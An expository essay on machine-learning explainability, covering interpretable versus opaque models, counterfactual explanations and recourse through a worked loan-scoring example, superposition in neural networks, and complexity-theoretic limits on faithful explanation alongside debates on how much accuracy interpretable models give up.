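# Explainability and performance in complex models, and counterfactual explanations for recourse

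## Opaque models, explanations and a worked loan example

Explainability in machine learning is the study of how people can understand what a predictive model does and why it produced a particular output. It matters most when a model helps decide something about a person, such as whether to grant them a loan or bail. Many models that predict well combine a large number of individually weak patterns in past data, and the resulting model can be far too large for anyone to read.

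One response to a model's opacity is a counterfactual explanation, which states how the input would have had to differ for the model to decide otherwise, without explaining the model's internal workings. For instance, a refused borrower might learn that the bank would have approved the loan if they had owed 5,000 euros less. If the borrower can pay off that much, the explanation also offers recourse, which is the ability to get the desired decision through actions available to them.

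Two questions recur in this subject. How much predictive performance does an organisation give up when it insists on a model that people can understand? If the model stays opaque, what does a counterfactual explanation offer the person affected by its decision?

### Scores, thresholds and the loan example

A feature is an input variable, such as a person's income. A classifier is a model that predicts a class (spam or not spam, approve or refuse) rather than a quantity. Classifiers commonly compute a score from the features and compare it with a threshold, the cut-off at which the decision changes. A human chooses the threshold, rather than the model learning it in training, as Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* notes. An engineer can therefore change it later, and a person whose details have not changed may then get a different decision.

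The University of Washington's *Classification*, a chapter of lecture notes, describes a classifier that scores restaurant reviews by adding up the weights of their words. It learns these weights from past reviews, such as 2.7 for "awesome", 1.5 for "great" and −2.1 for "terrible". A review that contains each of these words once scores 2.1, which is above 0, so the classifier labels it positive.

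A lender can score loan applications by the same method. Take this classifier, with all amounts in thousands of euros:

score = 0.05 × income − 0.10 × debt + 0.10 × savings − 1.5

The lender approves the loan when the score is 0 or more. One applicant has an income of 40, debt of 12 and savings of 2. Income adds 2.0 points, debt takes away 1.2, savings add 0.2 and the constant takes away 1.5. The total is −0.5, so the lender refuses the loan.

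The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which a classifier's decision switches. For this lender, it is the plane of all combinations of income, debt and savings that score exactly 0. At an income of 40, the lender approves as long as debt exceeds savings by no more than 5, but the applicant's debt exceeds savings by 10.

### From linear models to neural networks

The loan classifier is a linear model with one weight per feature and a constant, so an extra 1,000 euros of debt lowers the score by 0.10 points whatever the applicant earns or owns. This makes the model easy to follow but limits what it can represent. The University of Washington notes give the phrase "not good" as an example that a linear model of single words handles badly, because the model adds the positive weight of "good" regardless of the word before it. Using pairs of words as features helps, but the resulting model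 is more complex and needs more data before it outperforms the simple one.

An additive model replaces each weight with a curve:

score = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

Here β₀ is a constant and each function f depends on only one feature. The curve for savings might climb steeply up to 10 and then flatten, so that additional savings help an applicant more below 10 than above it. *DNAMite* (2024), a paper on additive models that predict the time until an event, calls a model a "glass box" if a collection of simple plots describes it completely. An additive model qualifies because one plot per feature describes it, and a linear model is the special case in which every plot is a straight line.

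*InterpretML* (Nori, Jenkins and colleagues, 2019) describes a modern version from Microsoft, the Explainable Boosting Machine. Its training procedure cycles through the features one at a time and adjusts each curve a little on every pass. To make a prediction, the program looks up the applicant's value on each curve and adds the results. The procedure can also detect pairs of features that matter jointly and add a term for each pair, so that debt could count differently at different incomes.

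A decision tree is a branching series of tests that ends in a decision. A lender's tree might first test whether income is at least 45. If it is, the lender approves anyone with debt below 20; if not, the lender approves anyone with savings of at least 6. Debt therefore doesn't affect the decision for a person who earns 40, and paying it off wouldn't help them get approved. Statisticians call this an interaction, because the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. No additive model without pair terms can reproduce this tree. The ranking is still rough, though, because a tree can only approximate a smooth slope with steps, and a small tree may do that worse than a straight line.

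Tree ensembles combine many trees. A random forest trains each tree on a different sample of the data and pools their votes, while boosting adds trees one after another, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. A person can read any single tree, but the decision depends on all of them. *Learning Optimal Fair Classification Trees* (2022) proposes a measure called "decision complexity", the minimum number of parameters a classifier needs to make a prediction on a new case. The linear loan model needs four, and the small tree has seven nodes (three tests and four outcomes). A forest of 500 trees with 31 nodes each has 15,500 nodes.

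A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the result through an activation function, which is a fixed nonlinear curve. In an example from Google, a unit receives the values 2, −1 and 3 with weights −1.3, 0.6 and 0.4. The weighted sum is −2.0, which the activation function turns into about 0.12, and the unit passes that number to the next layer. The activation function has to be nonlinear because a stack of purely linear layers is equivalent to one linear model. A large enough network with nonlinear activations can represent very intricate decision boundaries. Model classes with this ability, including large tree ensembles, are called expressive.

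### Interpretable models and post-hoc explanations

A model is interpretable if a person can follow its whole calculation, as with a small tree, a short list of rules or the loan formula. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) distinguishes two reasons why a person cannot follow an opaque model. The function may be too complicated for any human to comprehend, or its owner may keep it secret. The loan formula has only four numbers, but it is opaque to an applicant if the lender does not disclose them.

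Researchers and practitioners use the word "interpretable" loosely. Google's glossary calls decision forests "highly interpretable", which is hard to reconcile with a forest of 15,500 nodes. Rudin argues that no all-purpose definition can exist, because what makes a model understandable differs between domains.

A post-hoc explanation describes a finished model's behaviour and is produced by a separate method. In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) write f for the model and E(f) for the information the user receives about it, with E(f) = f for an interpretable model. The explanation of an opaque model is separate from the model itself, so it can be wrong. An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model does.

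Rudin argues that post-hoc explanations cannot be perfectly faithful, because a perfectly faithful explanation would equal the original model and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90 per cent of cases is wrong in the other 10 per cent, and the reader does not know which cases those are. Even an explanation that closely matches the model's outputs may use different features. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that race played a part in the fitted model, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a fitted model can use race to reproduce the scores even if COMPAS does not use it.

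She concludes that high-stakes decisions call for interpretable models, and she rejects the widespread belief that using them must reduce accuracy. Her argument about faithfulness is strongest against explanations that stand in for a whole model, but a statement about one case can be short and exactly true. For example, anyone with access to the lender's classifier can check the claim "with debt of 7 the score would have been 0" by running the altered application through it.

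### Attributions and counterfactuals

A feature attribution assigns each input feature a number for its contribution to a prediction. Many methods measure these contributions relative to a reference input, so the explanation can change with the choice of reference. Measured from zero, the refused applicant's attributions are +2.0 for income, −1.2 for debt and +0.2 for savings. Suppose the lender instead compares the applicant with a customer who has an income of 45, debt of 4 and savings of 5, and who scores 0.85. The attributions become −0.25 for income, −0.8 for debt and −0.3 for savings. Debt now has the largest effect, and income counts against the applicant instead of in their favour.

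Both sets of numbers are exact, because the model only adds up separate contributions. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) lists such exact explanations of individual predictions among the merits of the Explainable Boosting Machine. Yet neither set shows the applicant how much less debt would have been enough. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) similarly found, in studies on real-world data, that the importance weights of features were not enough to determine how those features affected decisions. Approximate weights also got worse as the number of features grew, whereas a small subset of features was usually enough for a counterfactual. The comparison covers only one type of counterfactual, so its results may not hold for others.

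In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, an article about European data-protection law, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed using counterfactuals to explain automated decisions. Their example is an applicant who earns £30,000 a year and is refused a loan, but would have got it with an income of £45,000. In their general form, counterfactual explanations give the values that led to a score and other values that would have led to a different score, with all remaining variables held constant.

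The applicant's score from the loan classifier is 0.5 points too low, so the change needed in any one feature is 0.5 divided by the size of that feature's weight.

| Change | Effect on the score | New score |
|---|---|---|
| Income rises by 10, from 40 to 50 | 0.05 × 10 = +0.5 | 0 |
| Debt falls by 5, from 12 to 7 | 0.10 × 5 = +0.5 | 0 |
| Savings rise by 5, from 2 to 7 | 0.10 × 5 = +0.5 | 0 |

Any of the three would have brought approval. So would a combination, such as paying off 3 of debt and saving 2 more, which also adds 0.5. In *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018) give the general condition for a linear model, which is that the changes, each multiplied by its weight, must add up to at least the shortfall. Infinitely many combinations meet this condition. Wachter and colleagues treat the smallest change as the ideal, but add that several different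 counterfactuals will often be more informative than the closest one.

Wachter and colleagues also distinguish the internal logic of an algorithm, which may involve millions of connected variables, from the external facts on which its decision depended. A counterfactual conveys only those facts. It is a statement about the model, so it can be true even when the model is wrong about the world. Their example is someone who trusts a person for being a Capricorn. A different birthday would have changed the belief, though birthdays have nothing to do with trustworthiness. Similarly, "with debt of 7 the lender would have approved" is true of the loan formula whether or not debt predicts missed payments.

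### From a counterfactual to recourse

Wachter and colleagues wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, and see what they could change to get a better one. A counterfactual serves the last aim only if it describes a change the person can make. *Monetizing Explainable AI* (2023) illustrates this with a job application. "If your CV had included Python, you would have got an interview" points to something the applicant can learn. A counterfactual that changes the applicant's native language may be just as true of the model, but it offers no recourse.

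Ustun and colleagues define recourse as a person's ability to obtain a desired outcome from a fixed model. They stress that a transparent model does not guarantee recourse, since even a simple linear classifier may leave some people with no way to change its decision. Its features may be impossible to alter, such as age, or the threshold may be out of reach. If the lender raised its threshold from 0 to 1, the applicant would be 1.5 points short. Clearing the whole debt of 12 would add only 1.2, so repaying debt would not be enough even though everyone could read the formula.

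Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, observe that counterfactuals show people where they need to get to, but not how to get there. This is true even when the target is reachable. In their example, which resembles the loan above, an applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a bank balance of $25,000 would have qualified with a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. Each alternative changes one figure and holds the other fixed, although people who earn more tend to save more. Karimi, Barthe and colleagues (2020), in *A survey of algorithmic recourse*, therefore separate two questions: what profile would have led to the loan, and what actions would have produced that profile. Answering the first requires knowing only how the model's inputs relate to its predictions, while answering the second also requires knowing how the inputs affect each other in the world.

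*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) proves that a program can find the smallest input change that flips a linear classifier's decision in time proportional to the size of the problem. An opaque model has no explicit formula for its decision boundary, so a search method has to find the boundary by querying the model with altered applications or by following its gradients, the rates at which the score changes as each input changes.

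## Why predictions built from many weak, interacting cues resist short explanation

A lender could publish all 15,500 nodes of its decision forest, and a refused applicant still would not know why they were refused. A useful explanation has to be much shorter than the model. Subhash and colleagues define an explanation's complexity as the mental effort needed to understand it, although the formulas researchers use mostly measure its size. They also note that simpler explanations are often less faithful to the model. How much a short explanation leaves out depends on how the model combines its inputs.

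### Many weak cues

Suppose a model predicts whether a borrower will repay from 1,000 yes-or-no cues, such as whether the borrower has kept the same phone number for five years. Each cue is right 52 per cent of the time, the cues err independently of one another, and the model follows the majority. On average 520 cues are right, with a standard deviation of about 16. The majority is therefore wrong only when the count falls about 1.3 standard deviations below its average, which happens in roughly one case in ten. Smaller votes do much worse (a coin toss settles ties):

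| Cues in the vote | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 52% |
| 10 | 55% |
| 100 | 66% |
| 300 | 76% |
| 1,000 | 90% |

An explanation that names ten cues thus describes a far weaker predictor than the model. If someone chose the ten in advance, their majority would agree with the full vote only about 55 per cent of the time. For each case, the explainer could instead pick ten cues that supported the prediction. Every item on that list would be true, but in a typical case about 480 cues point the other way, so the same method could produce ten reasons for the opposite prediction. A list would need 501 cues to guarantee the outcome whatever the remaining cues show.

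The rule "count the cues and follow the majority" is short, but the reasons for a particular prediction are long. If the model gives each cue its own weight, as a linear model does, the rule is long too, because it includes a thousand different weights.

The example depends heavily on the cues being independent. If each pair of cues had a correlation of 0.01, the full vote would be right about 65 per cent of the time, and a vote of 100 cues would be right 61 per cent of the time. Real cues overlap, as income and savings do, so a short list usually loses less accuracy than it does in the example with independent cues.

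### Interactions between features

In the vote, each cue carries a little information of its own, but when cues interact, a single cue can carry none. For example, the parity of a string of bits is 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even. When each bit is independently and equally likely to be 0 or 1, knowing one bit gives no information about the parity, and neither does knowing all but one, because the missing bit decides it.

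A decision tree that computes parity exactly has to test every bit on every path. If a path skipped a bit, its leaf would contain equal numbers of odd and even strings, and the tree would misclassify half of them. Each leaf therefore holds a single string, so a tree for n bits needs 2ⁿ leaves, which is 1,024 for 10 bits and 1,048,576 for 20. Allowing the tree to make some errors hardly helps. With 20 bits, a tree of 1,000 leaves can isolate at most 1,000 strings and classifies only half of the rest correctly, so its accuracy is at most 50.05 per cent.

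An additive model cannot compute parity even on two bits. It would have to put f₁(0) + f₂(1) and f₁(1) + f₂(0) at or above the threshold, and f₁(0) + f₂(0) and f₁(1) + f₂(1) below it. This is impossible because both pairs of scores add up to the same total. Adding a pair term solves the problem for two bits, but parity on n bits needs a term that involves all n of them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, traces work on such limits back to Minsky and Papert, who in 1969 studied which functions particular networks could represent.

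Feature attributions do not help much either. Shapley values, a common kind of attribution, average the effect of revealing a feature's value over every possible order of revealing the features. If a 10-bit string has parity 1 and the average parity is 0.5, each bit receives 0.05. These values correctly add up to the difference of 0.5, but they are the same for every string of odd parity.

Yet parity can be described in one line: count the ones and check whether the total is odd. The tree is huge because the language used for the explanation has no operation for counting. A person who knows the rule can apply it to 20 bits in seconds, but someone given only a tree or a list of attributions may never discover it.

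Parity is also an extreme case. In most tables of personal data, single features carry information, and the interactions that matter may involve only a few features at a time. If the outcome depends on the parity of three bits out of 20, a decision tree with eight leaves can predict it exactly. An explanation has to be long when many features interact and the language used for the explanation has no compact way to express the pattern.

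### Concepts spread over many units

Someone might hope to find a better vocabulary inside a neural network by working out what each unit detects. Early results encouraged this hope. Barez and colleagues recount that researchers in 2015 and 2016 found single units in language networks that tracked quotation marks, brackets or negation.

Many units in a neural network are hard to interpret because they respond to several unrelated concepts. Networks often use a distributed representation, which spreads each concept over many units and uses each unit for many concepts. The idea goes back to work by Hinton and others in 1986. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent concepts this way because they can store more concepts than they have units if each concept gets its own direction, meaning a particular pattern of values across the units.

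For example, two units can represent three concepts if the concepts' directions are 120 degrees apart. When several concepts are present, their patterns add together.

| Concepts present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| A and C | 0.5 | −0.87 |
| B and C | −1 | 0 |
| none, or all three | 0 | 0 |

A later unit can check for a concept by multiplying the two values by that concept's pattern and adding the results. A positive total means the concept is present. When only B is present, the check for B gives 1 and the checks for A and C each give −0.5. The method works for any one or two concepts, but it fails when all three appear together, because their patterns cancel out and the network cannot distinguish this case from an empty input.

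Someone who looks at one unit at a time will misread this network. A value of −0.5 in unit 1 can come from B or C. Unit 2 is 0 for A and has the same value for B alone as for A and B together, although A may decide the prediction. Labelling unit 1 "the A unit" would be roughly right when A occurs alone and wrong in several other cases.

Superposition is useful when concepts rarely occur together. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, a 2022 paper from the AI company Anthropic, Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to store five features in two units. When the features were often active at the same time, the networks stored only the two most important. When each feature was rarely active, the networks stored all five as directions that formed a pentagon. In a larger network with 1,000 units, two random directions typically overlap by only about 3 per cent, so the network can store many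 more than 1,000 concepts with little interference between any two.

Researchers try to recover the directions with sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks trained to rewrite a model's internal values as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary. Barez and colleagues report that by mid-2024 these methods could extract features from models with billions of parameters. They also list failure modes: some dictionary items duplicate one another, some split a single concept into pieces, and retraining with a different random seed can produce a different dictionary. Some researchers instead train networks with sparse connections, so that there is less to untangle.

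A good dictionary of concepts would let people name what the network represents, but a single prediction could still take a long explanation if thousands of the recovered concepts each push it slightly.

### Patterns that people cannot perceive

A concept inside a network may also have no counterpart in human perception. In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that image classifiers use patterns that predict the label well but are invisible to people. They took small photographs in ten classes and altered each one too slightly for a person to notice, but enough that an existing network assigned it to a different, randomly chosen class. For example, the network might now classify a dog as a cat. They then labeled each altered photograph with its new class and trained a new network on these photographs alone.

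Nearly all the training labels looked wrong to a person, yet the fresh network classified about 63 per cent of unaltered test photographs correctly, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. It could have learnt to do this only from the faint patterns that the alterations had added, so those patterns must also occur in real photographs of the labelled classes.

Later work narrowed the conclusion. In a response published the same year, Nakkiran made altered images that fooled a network but taught a new network nothing useful, so not every such weakness reflects a predictive pattern. In 2023, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, by Li, Wang and colleagues, reported that the invisible patterns were much less useful for networks that learn without labels, for example by filling in hidden parts of an image. The paper concluded that the patterns act more like shortcuts for one way of training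 than like general properties of the objects.

Even if the patterns are only shortcuts, they affect the classifier's predictions. An explanation in terms of ears and fur leaves them out, and one that includes them has to describe arrays of pixel values that mean nothing to the reader. This is less of a problem for a loan model, because each column in the lender's table has a name, but the problem can return when the lender uses raw text, images or thousands of derived variables.

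### Description length and explanation error

These examples concern particular models and kinds of explanation. A general limit needs a measure of length that doesn't depend on whether the explanation is a tree or a formula. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) uses Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a function g, written K(g), is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes g for every input. Changing the programming language alters K(g) by at most a constant, because a program that translates between the two languages has a fixed length. Parity is simple by this measure, however large its tree. No general method exists for computing K, so it is useful for proofs but not for scoring actual explanations.

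Rao treats an explanation as a simpler function g that stands in for the model f. He counts g as interpretable if K(g) is at most k, where k is a limit on what a person can take in. The explanation error is the smallest error that any such function can achieve:

ε_f(k) = inf { E(f, g) : K(g) ≤ k }

Here inf denotes the greatest lower bound. E(f, g) can be the average disagreement between f and g over a distribution of inputs, or the largest disagreement on any input.

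His complexity gap theorem states that if an explanation g is simpler than the model f, with K(g) smaller than K(f) by more than a fixed constant, then g and f give different outputs for at least one input. If they agreed on every input, g's program would also compute f, and it would be shorter than the shortest program for f, which is impossible.

The theorem is true almost by definition, and it doesn't show how often the explanation is wrong. A simple model used to explain a loan model could match it on all but one of a million applications. If error is measured as the largest disagreement, the simple model has an error of 1, the same as one that gets every application wrong.

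Rao argues from these results that no regulatory framework can simultaneously pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand, and negligible explanation error. His proof relies on the error growing as the model's complexity rises further above the human limit. But the bound he cites is the smallest possible difference between two distinct outputs, which does not depend on the complexity gap. He has therefore shown that some error is unavoidable, but not that it must be large enough to matter.

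Rao makes a stronger claim about random functions. Suppose a coin toss decides the yes-or-no answer for each of the 2ⁿ strings of n bits. Rao states that, with probability at least 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, every explanation of up to about 2ⁿ − n bits is wrong on at least a quarter of the strings. For any fixed explanation, the chance of matching the coin tosses on at least three quarters of the strings is at most e^(−2ⁿ/8), or about 2^(−0.18 × 2ⁿ). There are fewer than 2^(k+1) explanations of at most k bits, so the chance that any of them matches this well is at most 2^(k + 1 − 0.18 × 2ⁿ).

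That bound is tiny only when k is below roughly 0.18 × 2ⁿ. At the length Rao states, it exceeds 1 and proves nothing. The claim as printed is also false for average error, because an explanation could store the answers for three quarters of the strings and, for the rest, give whichever answer is more common among them. It would be wrong on at most one string in eight, and for large n it would need only slightly more than 0.75 × 2ⁿ bits.

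Even under the corrected version, an explanation for 20-bit strings needs about 189,000 bits, or 27,000 characters of plain text, before it can be right on more than three quarters of them. But a model that predicts well on new cases must have learned some regularity in the data, and a random function has none. Rao suggests only that complex systems may behave like random functions in certain regions of their input space.

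For smoother models, Rao examines how the length of an explanation grows with the number of features. A function is L-Lipschitz if its output changes by at most L for each unit of distance between inputs. Any such function can be approximated within an error δ by dividing the input space into a grid of small cells and storing one value per cell. With d features scaled from 0 to 1, each side of the grid needs about L√d/(2δ) divisions. If L is 1 and δ is 0.1, one feature needs 5 cells, two features need 64, and ten features need about 1.1 trillion.

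These figures suffice for every Lipschitz function, but many such functions have far shorter descriptions. A linear function of ten features, for example, takes eleven numbers. Rao offers a lower bound to show that exponential growth is intrinsic to the problem, but solving his formula for the number of bits gives a minimum of about d × log(L/δ), which grows only in proportion to d. As printed, the formula also gives a nonzero error for explanations of a constant function, which one number describes perfectly.

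A counting argument shows that, for the hardest functions, the length of an accurate explanation grows exponentially with the number of features. With ten features, L = 1 and a permitted error just below 0.1, the space has room for 5¹⁰, or nearly 9.8 million, separate bumps, each of which can independently point up or down. An accurate explanation has to reproduce the direction of every bump, so most of these functions need about 9.8 million bits. The number of features alone does not determine whether a trained model resembles one of these functions or a linear one.

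The structure of the data can also help. Rao shows that if real cases occupy only a small part of the input space, the exponent depends on the effective number of dimensions. In his example, the data have 1,000 features but lie close to a 10-dimensional surface, so the exponent falls from 1,000 to 10. The guarantee covers only inputs that resemble the data, so an explanation that relies on it could fail for an altered application unlike any the lender has seen.

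An explanation can also be local, covering only the neighbourhood of one person's case. A global explanation works in every neighbourhood, so the best local explanation is at least as accurate there as any global one of the same length. Rao also claims that the length needed grows only with the logarithm of Lr/δ, where r is the neighbourhood's radius. His argument is sound when r is at most δ/L, because one stored value is then accurate enough. For larger neighbourhoods, he divides the space into many small regions and has a program return the right value for each, but he does not count the bits needed to store those values. When they are counted, the length again grows exponentially with the number of features.

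The loan example illustrates the sound part of the result. The lender's score changes by at most 0.15 points per 1,000 euros of distance between two applications, so the statement "your score is −0.5" is accurate to within 0.05 points for every application within about 333 euros of the applicant's. The nearest approved application is about 3,330 euros away, so this short explanation contains nothing about how to get the loan. An explanation that extends to the decision boundary has to describe how the score changes. That description is short for a linear formula but may be long for an intricate model.

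### An inequality for completely faithful explanations

A model's size alone does not show that its behaviour is hard to describe, since a network with billions of weights could compute parity. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, start from the complexity of the task instead. They prove that, for every AI system, input x and output y:

−log Q(y|x) + L|e| + 2 log(L|e| + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c

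With logarithms to base 2 and programs written in bits, the symbols have these meanings:

- Q(y|x) is the probability that the system produces y when given x. The term −log Q(y|x) is small if the system considered y likely, so a low average over correct outputs indicates good performance.
- e is a completely faithful explanation of the system's behaviour on x, and |e| is its length in characters. A fixed interpretation program must be able to calculate from e the probability of every possible output, as precisely as anyone wants.
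- L is the largest number of bits needed to encode one character, which is 7 for the basic ASCII character set. It has no connection with the Lipschitz constant.
- C(y|x) is the conditional Kolmogorov complexity of y, the length of the shortest program that produces y when given x.
- c is a constant that depends on the programming language and the interpretation program, but not on the AI system, the input or the output.

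The proof uses the explanation e to build a program that produces y from x. The program contains e and uses it to compute the system's probability for each output. A standard coding method gives likelier outputs shorter codes, so about −log Q(y|x) further bits are enough to identify y. The logarithmic term is the number of bits needed to mark where e ends, and c covers the interpreter and the decoder. The program cannot be shorter than C(y|x), because C(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that produces y from x.

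For example, suppose an output has a complexity of 10,000 bits and the system gives it a probability of 2^(−1,000), so that −log Q(y|x) is 1,000. Ignoring c, the two terms that contain the explanation's length must add up to at least 9,000 bits. The logarithmic term contributes about 26 bits, so the explanation itself must be at least about 8,974 bits long, or about 1,280 characters at 7 bits per character.

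A person can read 1,280 characters in a minute or so, so this limit is less severe than it may sound. An output this complex would have to be at least about 1,430 characters of ASCII text, which makes the explanation nearly as long as the text it explains. The minimum rises as outputs become longer and more complex.

Suzuki and Wang also prove the inequality for averages over all the inputs and outputs that a system meets. From this they derive what they call a quadrilemma, four conditions that cannot all hold together:

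- the task is complex, so that the average of C(y|x) is large
- the system performs well, so that the average of −log Q(y|x) is small
- people can interpret the explanation, which requires it to be short
- the explanation is completely faithful.

Suzuki and Wang use length in place of interpretability, so they do not have to define interpretability. They need to assume only that very long explanations are incomprehensible, even though some short ones may be too. A long explanation can be easy to understand if it is regular, such as "01" repeated a million times. They answer this objection by noting that a regular text has a short equivalent, which the inequality also rules out.

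The source code and weights of a published model are a completely faithful explanation in this sense, and Suzuki and Wang estimate how far they exceed human capacity. Someone who read 238 words a minute without pause would take in about 4 billion bits a year. A model with 7 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, contains 28 billion bits and would take seven years to read. The record for memorising digits of pi is 70,000 digits, or about 233,000 bits. These figures show that nobody can read the weights, but only the complexity of the task can rule out a much shorter description of the same behaviour.

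### Where the inequality applies

For a loan classifier, the inequality gives no useful limit for a single decision. The output is yes or no, so one of two short programs, "print yes" or "print no", always produces it. C(y|x) therefore never exceeds a small constant, which c can absorb. A completely faithful explanation is also trivially short. "Refuse, with probability 1" satisfies the definition because it gives the probability of every possible output for that applicant, but it gives no reason for the refusal.

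The bound could become more informative if a whole batch of decisions counts as one output. For 10,000 applicants, C(y|x) can reach about 10,000 bits. It will be far lower if a simple rule determines the correct decisions, since a short program can then apply the rule to every application. If repayment depends largely on chance, even the best model can't predict many outcomes confidently, so −log Q(y|x) accounts for most of the complexity and the explanation can stay short. The bound requires a long explanation only when the outcomes follow patterns that are both predictable and complicated.

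The same consideration applies to systems that write text, because many different replies to an open-ended question can be equally good, and even an excellent system gives each of them a very low probability. −log Q(y|x) may then be close to C(y|x), leaving little for the explanation to account for. Suzuki and Wang acknowledge this but say the two quantities are not close in general. For example, a system that recites a long statute from memory gives the correct text a probability near 1, but no short program can produce that text from the prompt. A completely faithful explanation therefore has to contain nearly all of the statute's information, although most readers would be satisfied to hear that the system recited the statute.

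The constant c is negative, and its size reflects the length of the interpretation program. An interpreter with a 28-billion-bit language model built into it could interpret very short explanations, and the inequality would then set no limit for any output of ordinary length. Similarly, a specialist can reconstruct much more from one sentence than a newcomer can. The inequality is most informative when the interpreter is simple compared with the output.

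Suzuki and Wang name two further limitations. Their result covers only complete faithfulness, so it doesn't show how short an explanation could be if it were right 95 per cent of the time. Kolmogorov complexity also ignores running time, so a short description may need more steps than a person could carry out by hand.

They conclude that explanations should cover the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for the application, and that AI governance should assume explanations are incomplete. They count counterfactual explanations and recourse among the methods that describe only part of a system's behaviour. A partial description can still be exactly true, as the counterfactuals for the refused loan applicant are.

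An organisation can also keep its explanations completely faithful by making its decisions with a simpler model that people can follow. Suzuki and Wang count this as sacrificing performance. An organisation cannot use their inequality to predict how much performance it would lose on a given task, because C(y|x) is practically impossible to compute. They hypothesise that tasks such as writing text have no short program that does them well.

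## How much accuracy interpretable models give up

In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman, who invented the random forest, argued in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* that accuracy and simplicity conflict, a problem he called the Occam dilemma. He wrote that linear regression gives a fairly interpretable picture of how an outcome depends on its inputs but usually predicts less accurately than a neural network. He graded decision trees A+ for interpretability and B for prediction.

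Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, replies that the conflict generally disappears for tables of data in which chance partly determines the outcome. She cites evidence against Breiman from a published comment on his paper by Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac. Hoadley reported that all his models with 27 to 36 characteristics performed equally well on the test sample, and that his scorecard slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 connection weights. Breiman answered that Fair Isaac's method was an exception, but Rudin considers it the norm.

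### Why noise can favour simple models

An outcome is noisy if it can differ between people with identical recorded features. Two borrowers may have the same income, debt and savings, but one loses their job and misses payments while the other does not. No model that uses only those three features can predict both cases correctly.

Breiman noticed that a class of models often contains many different models with about the same minimum error. He called this the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. The Rashomon set is the set of models whose error is within a small margin of the lowest error in the class.

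Rudin argues that noise enlarges the set of models that perform about as well as the best one. Noise makes a model's measured error vary more from sample to sample, and complex models fitted to noisy data do worse on new cases. When analysts see the poor test results, they restrict the search to a simpler class of models, where a larger fraction performs about as well as the best in that class.

Noise can narrow the difference in accuracy between two models. Suppose a complex and a simple loan model disagree about 4 per cent of applicants. If the features determined repayment completely and the complex model were right about all these applicants, the simple model would be 4 percentage points less accurate. If instead the complex model's prediction comes true for only 60 per cent of them, the simple model is right about the other 40 per cent, and the difference shrinks to 0.04 × (0.6 − 0.4),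 or 0.8 points. If the complex model is the best available and the Rashomon set includes models within 1 point of the best, the simple model belongs to it. In a test on 1,000 applicants, the simple model would match or beat the complex one about 12 per cent of the time.

Rudin then argues that a large enough Rashomon set probably includes whole neighbourhoods of similar functions, and that such a neighbourhood often includes a simpler function than the one at its centre. For example, the curve x + 0.02x³ stays within 0.02 of the straight line x when x is between −1 and 1, so a Rashomon set that contains every function within 0.02 of the curve also contains the line.

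The argument requires both enough noise and a class of simple models that can closely approximate the good complex ones. Noise does not guarantee a close approximation. Suppose an outcome matches the parity of 20 random bits 60 per cent of the time. The parity rule is then right in 60 per cent of cases, but a tree with 1,000 leaves is right in only about 50 per cent. Without noise the gap would be 50 points, so noise reduces it to 10 but does not remove it. Whether real tables resemble this example or Hoadley's credit data is an empirical question.

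Rudin's claim that simple models suffice is about noisy outcomes such as loan defaults, repeat offences and equipment failures. She accepts that image and language tasks are different, and that very complex neural networks dominate these fields. If a photograph contains a chair, the label "chair" is correct every time, so a more elaborate model can keep getting closer to perfect accuracy.

### Weak examples of simple models

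Rudin calls a model "simple" if it fits on an index card or a sheet of paper, and she includes additive models and optimised trees. She suspects that Breiman was thinking mainly of linear models and of trees built with CART, his 1984 algorithm. Judging interpretable models by these two types can understate how accurate they could be.

The risk that a person will commit another crime falls with age and then levels off. A linear model cannot represent this pattern, but an additive model can with one curve. CART chooses one split at a time and prunes the tree afterwards, without searching for the best overall tree. If the outcome is the parity of two yes-or-no features, for example, CART may start with an irrelevant feature that happens to look useful in the sample, although a tree with four leaves would predict the outcome perfectly.

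The choice of interpretable model can matter a great deal for accuracy. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 interpretable methods on 216 real datasets, tuning each method separately for every dataset and testing it on held-out data. On the 137 datasets with a numerical outcome, the Explainable Boosting Machine ranked first. Symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, came next, along with an additive neural network and a polynomial model. Plain linear models ranked near the bottom, so using them to represent all interpretable models would overestimate how much accuracy such models give up.

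The results were much closer on the 79 datasets with a yes-or-no outcome. The Explainable Boosting Machine had a slight lead, and naive Bayes, a method that treats the features as independent within each class, did poorly. The other methods' results overlapped so much that Billa and colleagues could not establish a stable ranking. Measures of a dataset's size, class balance and difficulty did not reliably predict which method would do best on it.

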